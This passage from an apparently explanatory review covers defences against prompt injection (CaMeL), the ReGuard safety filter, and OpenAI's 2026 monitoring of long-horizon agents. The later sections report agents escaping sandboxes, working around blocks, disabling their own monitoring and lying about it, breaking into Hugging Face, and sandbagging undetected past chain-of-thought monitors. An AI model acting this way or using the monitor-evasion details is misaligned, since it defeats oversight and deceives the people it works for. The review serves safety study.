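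Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo by dividing its tools among specialised agents, and tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded most often against GPT-4.1, at 36.1%, and never against GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed in advance, so attacks that adapt to the model might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

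The experiments used no security policies, so these results concern only control flow. Even without them, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models seem to lose less because they write better plans.

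Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can make another call, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that case. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, which the main agent's program then used as if it were the requested data. CaMeL also needs to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions before either version worked reasonably well.

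Planning in advance is even harder for an agent that uses a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible by having the privileged model write a plan with many fallback branches. At each branch, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another quarantined call compares the description with the expected state in the plan. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

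On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, this agent retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a detailed plan helped them more than the loss of feedback hurt. But policies are hard to apply here because the effect of a click, unlike that of a call to `send_email`, depends on what is on the screen. False information about the screen can therefore steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but neither check removed the problem.

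### A filter that looks ahead

CaMeL's policies check the arguments of one tool call at a time and don't predict what will happen afterwards. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues instead base their approach on a call's consequences. They built ReGuard, a safety filter for language-model agents, on an idea from control engineering, where such filters keep robots and vehicles away from states that lead to an accident.

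A safety filter has a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for switching between them. The monitor estimates whether the agent's proposed action would still leave a way to stay safe. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes an action from the fallback policy. Most guardrails for language models have only a monitor and refuse when it flags an action, which doesn't help if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle.

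The developer first defines a failure margin *ℓ*(*s*), which measures how far each state of the world *s* is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For an agent that must stay within a budget, the margin can be the budget minus the amount spent. For a car, it can be the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The agent can't observe the state directly, so the filter works from *z*, its representation of the text that the agent has seen and the actions it has taken. The safety value of a situation is the lowest margin that will occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from then on:

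*V*(*z*) = max over policies of (min over time of *ℓ*(*s*)).

A negative value means the agent can no longer avoid failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Ordinary rewards add up over time, so a good result later can compensate for a bad one now. Taking the minimum instead prevents this, so a car that drives well after a crash does not make up for the crash.

The filter can calculate the value one step at a time. If action *a* leads to the next state *s′* and the next situation *z′*, then

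*Q*(*z*, *a*) = min(*ℓ*(*s′*), average of *V*(*z′*)),

*V*(*z*) = max over actions of *Q*(*z*, *a*).

The first line takes the lower of two values: the margin right after the action and the lowest margin still to come. The average is needed when the outcome is uncertain. The second line assumes that the agent then chooses the safest action. The filter uses *Q* as its monitor, its fallback policy picks the action with the highest *Q*, and it intervenes when the proposed action's *Q* is zero or less.

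### Three steps with a bill at the end

Suppose an agent manages an account that holds $1,400 and must stay above $1,000, so the margin is $400. The bank will collect a $300 bill at the third step. At each step, the agent can transfer $40 into the account from savings, do nothing, or make a $200 purchase that it can't cancel. It proposes the purchase at the first step. The table shows the margin after each step if the agent takes the safest available action at the second and third steps.

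| First action | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $200 | $240 | −$20 | −20 |
| Do nothing | $400 | $440 | $180 | 180 |
| Transfer $40 | $440 | $480 | $220 | 220 |

The recursion works backwards from the bill. If the agent has bought the item and then made a transfer, its best option at the third step is another transfer, which leaves a margin of −$20, so the value before that step is −20. At the second step, a transfer gives min(240, −20) = −20 and doing nothing gives −60, so the value is still −20. At the first step, buying gives min(200, −20) = −20.

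A monitor that checked only the next state would calculate a margin of $200 and approve the purchase. The safety filter blocks the purchase and makes the transfer instead. After the bill, the account holds $1,220, so the same purchase would leave $1,020. The filter would then allow it, provided no other bill was coming.

In training, Pandya and colleagues use a slightly different equation, because repeated updates with the original one may not settle on an answer:

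*Q*(*z*, *a*) = (1 − *γ*) × *ℓ*(*s′*) + *γ* × min(*ℓ*(*s′*), max over next actions of *Q*(*z′*, *a′*)),

where *γ* is a number below 1. The extra term gives the immediate margin some weight of its own, which makes the filter more optimistic about failures further ahead. In the example, a *γ* of 0.99 gives the purchase a value of about −15, and the filter still blocks it. With a *γ* of 0.9, the value is about 25, and the filter would let the purchase through.

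### Tests in driving, shopping and advice

Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in simulators. It learned from the outcomes of actions, such as collisions, rather than from human labels. When ReGuard has to write a fallback action in words, it combines the original model's next-token scores with the learned safety values to keep the text fluent.

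In the main test, a model steers a simulated car past obstacles. It receives a written description of the car's position and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The comparison included a filter with access to the simulator's true state, so its result is roughly the best achievable. It also included general-purpose models given only a prompt, and two "myopic" models trained on judgments of single actions, one using judgments from that filter and the other using judgments from a language model.

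| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, judged by that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard used only the text but came within eight points of the filter that had full access. The two myopic models differed mainly in how their actions were judged, so training on single actions can work if the judge already accounts for long-term consequences, but most real tasks have no such judge. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training on the driving task, and GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason, so their scores are weak evidence about what a current model could do.

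ReGuard's monitor rarely (1% of the time) blocked an action from which the best possible recovery would have succeeded. But it caught only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback policy failed to recover. Its predictions were accurate about whether an expert could still save the car but too optimistic about whether the fallback policy could.

The researchers then had ReGuard supervise three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, without retraining it for each. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, that they had trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it raised an alarm, which isn't an option in a real moving car.

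Adding a fallback policy to LlamaGuard barely helped, even when it was the myopic policy, which had reached the goal 81.9% of the time on its own. LlamaGuard detected danger only one step ahead, when it was often too late to avoid it. A monitor has to detect danger while its particular fallback can still work, so Pandya and colleagues train the two together.

The shopping test is closer to ordinary tool use. The agent starts with a cart that exceeds a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. The Llama-3.1-8B agent removed items without considering which expensive ones would remain, and in one case finished at $118.98. It succeeded with five of eight carts, while ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven. Eight carts are too few to establish much, but GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable general model may not need a special filter for such a simple problem.

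In the third test, the model could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard's advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent. ReGuard's input included the correct steering action, which the filter with full access had calculated, so this test measures how well ReGuard persuaded the driver, not how well it judged what to do.

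### Written policies or a trainable definition of failure

The two designs require different preparation. CaMeL needs a policy for each sensitive tool, a description of each tool's results, and some way to decide which people and sources to trust. A developer can change a policy without retraining a model. ReGuard needs a numerical definition of failure and a simulator that reports when failure occurs, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks lack a reliable simulator. A breach of confidentiality, for example, is much harder to score or simulate than a collision or an exceeded budget. ReGuard also learns one definition of failure at a time, so a user with different limits may need a newly trained filter.

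CaMeL's guarantee holds however badly the quarantined model behaves, provided that the interpreter is correct and the policies express what the user wants. ReGuard's theory also offers a guarantee: an agent that starts in a safe situation and always follows the ideal filter can avoid failure. But ReGuard is a learned approximation of that filter. Its failure rate of 18.8% was measured in a simple driving game and could be higher in situations unlike those in training.

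When CaMeL fails, it usually leaves a task unfinished or asks for approval again. The user can see this and do the job some other way. ReGuard's errors are harder to see. If it underestimates the risk, it does nothing until the agent can no longer recover. If it overestimates the risk, it replaces a good action with one of its own, such as cancelling an order or moving money, which also has consequences. ReGuard could then do more harm than good, like the critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested.

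Each design also misses problems that the other can address. Unless someone has written a policy about the running total, CaMeL could allow ten purchases that are each permitted but together exhaust the user's account. ReGuard could learn from the balance alone to prevent this. But its definition of failure does not account for where an instruction came from. If a web page redirected the agent to buy the wrong item within the budget, the margin would remain positive and the filter would not intervene.

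Combining CaMeL and ReGuard takes some care, because ReGuard reads the same untrusted text as the agent, and Pandya and colleagues' three tests did not include text written to mislead it. If ReGuard's fallback policy could insert any tool call into a CaMeL program, outside data could again add steps to the plan. A developer could avoid this by letting the filter stop a call but not replace it, or by having the privileged model write the permitted fallbacks into the program in advance. The first option gives up the fallback policy's ability to recover, and the second works only for emergencies the privileged model has foreseen.

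## OpenAI's long-horizon model: monitoring sequences of actions in use

CaMeL and ReGuard check tool calls one at a time. When an agent works alone for hours or days, some failures are visible only across many calls. In 2026, OpenAI encountered several such failures with a model trained for long tasks and responded with a monitor that reads the whole trajectory.

### Incidents in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI was allowing limited internal use of under monitoring. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry.

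In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and posted its results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

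In another case, the model was working on a problem for which other systems had made successful private submissions. It tried to obtain their solutions from the evaluation's servers, and when an automated check blocked the attempt, it worked around the check. It stated this aim both to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like these.

### Why acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result

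Suppose an agent is allowed to read a customer list, convert files to another format and upload files to a project's website. Rules for each tool would allow each call, but the three calls in that order could publish the customer list. CaMeL's tags are designed to catch this kind of leak, but they don't cover every way steps can combine.

In the second incident, the earlier refusal changed how the later actions should be judged. A request that looks routine by itself is unacceptable if its purpose is to get something that a check has just denied. A monitor that receives only the latest request has no record of the refusal.

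Persistence also gives an agent more chances to get past a barrier. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Long tasks also made it harder for OpenAI's models to retain their instructions. OpenAI trained the new model to retain them and reports that it then stayed within its limits for longer.

### The first monitor and its results

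The monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Unlike ReGuard, it doesn't substitute a safer action. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new evaluations and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

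To test the safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of environments where it had previously misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the misses were of low severity. In one miss, the model started another agent session with broader permissions than it needed. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, but failed. In a third, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. The last two did limited harm partly because the attempts failed.

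OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI published no detection rate, number of cases or false-alarm rate, and it ran the test in environments with known failures. The reruns also could not reproduce the original behaviour exactly. OpenAI has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less often, which makes the missing false-alarm rate more important.

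In his newsletter thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for disclosing the incidents. But he rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer for models that keep trying to escape their restrictions and are getting better at it.

### Wider coverage after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI agents under test also broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Until then, OpenAI's monitoring had focused on internal use and major reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August, extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger GPT-6 Astra, monitoring covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation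 as running the monitored models.

In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) set out the current system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how its layers work:

- Probes read the model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious. A random 5% of what they pass also goes to the next layer. Major reinforcement learning runs and internal coding work skip the probes and go there directly.
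- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. For those runs and that coding work, it does so at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.
- An investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events behind a flag. It can read earlier transcripts, check the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in isolation to test the evidence.

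When monitoring surfaces a concern, further automated investigation follows, and human responders become involved. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the concern surfacing. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work.

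OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, when a model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is the stronger evidence, because OpenAI had built the system with the Hugging Face attack in mind. Both results come from OpenAI itself. These response times are fast enough for an attack that unfolds over a day, but too slow to have stopped the GitHub post once the model was ready to send it.

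OpenAI now monitors customers' use of Astra in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the monitor runs alongside the agent rather than approving each action first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, and in some products the user can review the alert and resume. Some API requests carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can read them but can't link them into a trajectory or pause the conversation automatically.

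### Outside testers, and agents that disabled monitoring

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports the most direct independent test. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. They had access to the company's code and the monitors' instructions, interviewed about a dozen staff, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Their findings concern the internal system as of 21 July, so they neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's claims about the later version.

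Two incidents in October showed the risk was real. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that an employee told a GPT-6.1 Sol agent not to send messages about a task, and the agent took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, an Astra agent migrating a program removed its monitoring and falsely told the user it hadn't. Neither incident compromised an outside service.

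Zorz (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the reason for the behaviour is still unknown. The first agent may have read its instruction too broadly, but the second agent's false report is harder to explain that way. A monitor offers little protection if the agent it supervises can edit the code that runs the monitor. OpenAI is making monitoring harder for agents to disable and is investigating whether its agents tend to evade it.

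### What the chain of thought adds

An agent's actions often leave its purpose unclear. It may delete a file because the task requires it, by mistake, or to hide something, and its reasoning may show which. OpenAI has found that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. In the private solutions case, the model wrote plainly in its reasoning what it was doing. OpenAI's monitors read ordinary text, without the Behavior Cues that would make reasoning easier to find and interrupt.

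OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI tests this with monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. Each monitor's score, called g-mean², is the share of cases with some property that it detects, multiplied by the share of cases without the property that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

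Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the chain of thought, and generally when the monitor saw everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only the actions. Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence, and some chains were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed at greater lengths but remained in two tests. In those tests, a change OpenAI had made to the task influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the change.

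Two abilities make such omissions easier. One is solving problems without writing out the steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how difficult a mathematics problem could be before a model with no chain of thought solved it only half the time, measuring difficulty by how long the problem takes a person. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

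The other ability is control over the reasoning text. Models that OpenAI tested in early 2026 followed instructions about their reasoning text less well than instructions about their answers, but Astra is much better at controlling its reasoning text. In chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, it followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. AISI also found an increase in its own test, from 48% to 93%, but did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

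OpenAI tested this mostly by instructing Astra to misbehave and hide it. When told to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge without being caught, Astra evaded a monitor that read its reasoning in about nine out of ten cases, whereas the monitor caught Sol nearly every time. Reading the actions too would help little, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. In tests of sabotage, a specialised monitor that read the full trajectory caught nearly everything, although Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's regular monitoring system from giving an incident the highest priority.

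When Astra had to solve a difficult mathematics problem secretly while doing other work, it could not hide the reasoning it needed, and the full-trajectory monitor always detected it. Chain-of-thought monitoring is therefore most useful for detecting misbehaviour that requires extended planning, but models can do a growing range of tasks without such planning.

This also bears on OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned. In 54,218 simulated internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor relied on the chain of thought, which reveals less for Astra, so part of the difference may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Part of it is probably real, because when OpenAI looked at what the models did after hitting a barrier, Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%.

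AISI's findings are less reassuring. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra often reasoned about whether a target was off limits and attacked it anyway. It also often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it could behave differently in a real network.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI aims to hide a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score its work during reinforcement learning. It expects that enough training pressure on the chain of thought would make it less useful for monitoring. The same risk led Cui and colleagues to teach their cues by imitation.

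OpenAI has accidentally let graders see the reasoning of some recent models during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of these lapses. OpenAI considered them less worrying after studying their effects, and the outside reviewer mostly agreed.

Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning may not stop the model from gaining control over it. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind acted on Astra, yet Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and other OpenAI researchers report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. Better text prediction in pretraining and some architecture changes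 improve the ability to reason without a chain of thought. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as capabilities improve, although they call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Astra's architecture had already caused concern outside OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before each word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might extend until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning text, but that does not settle how much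 the architecture contributed to Astra's ability to reason without text.

OpenAI is looking for alternatives, including monitors that read internal activity and training that encourages informative reasoning without rewarding concealment. It says it will not let monitoring decline further beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not specified the limit. OpenAI has also released much of its monitorability test suite, so other developers can measure their own models the same way.
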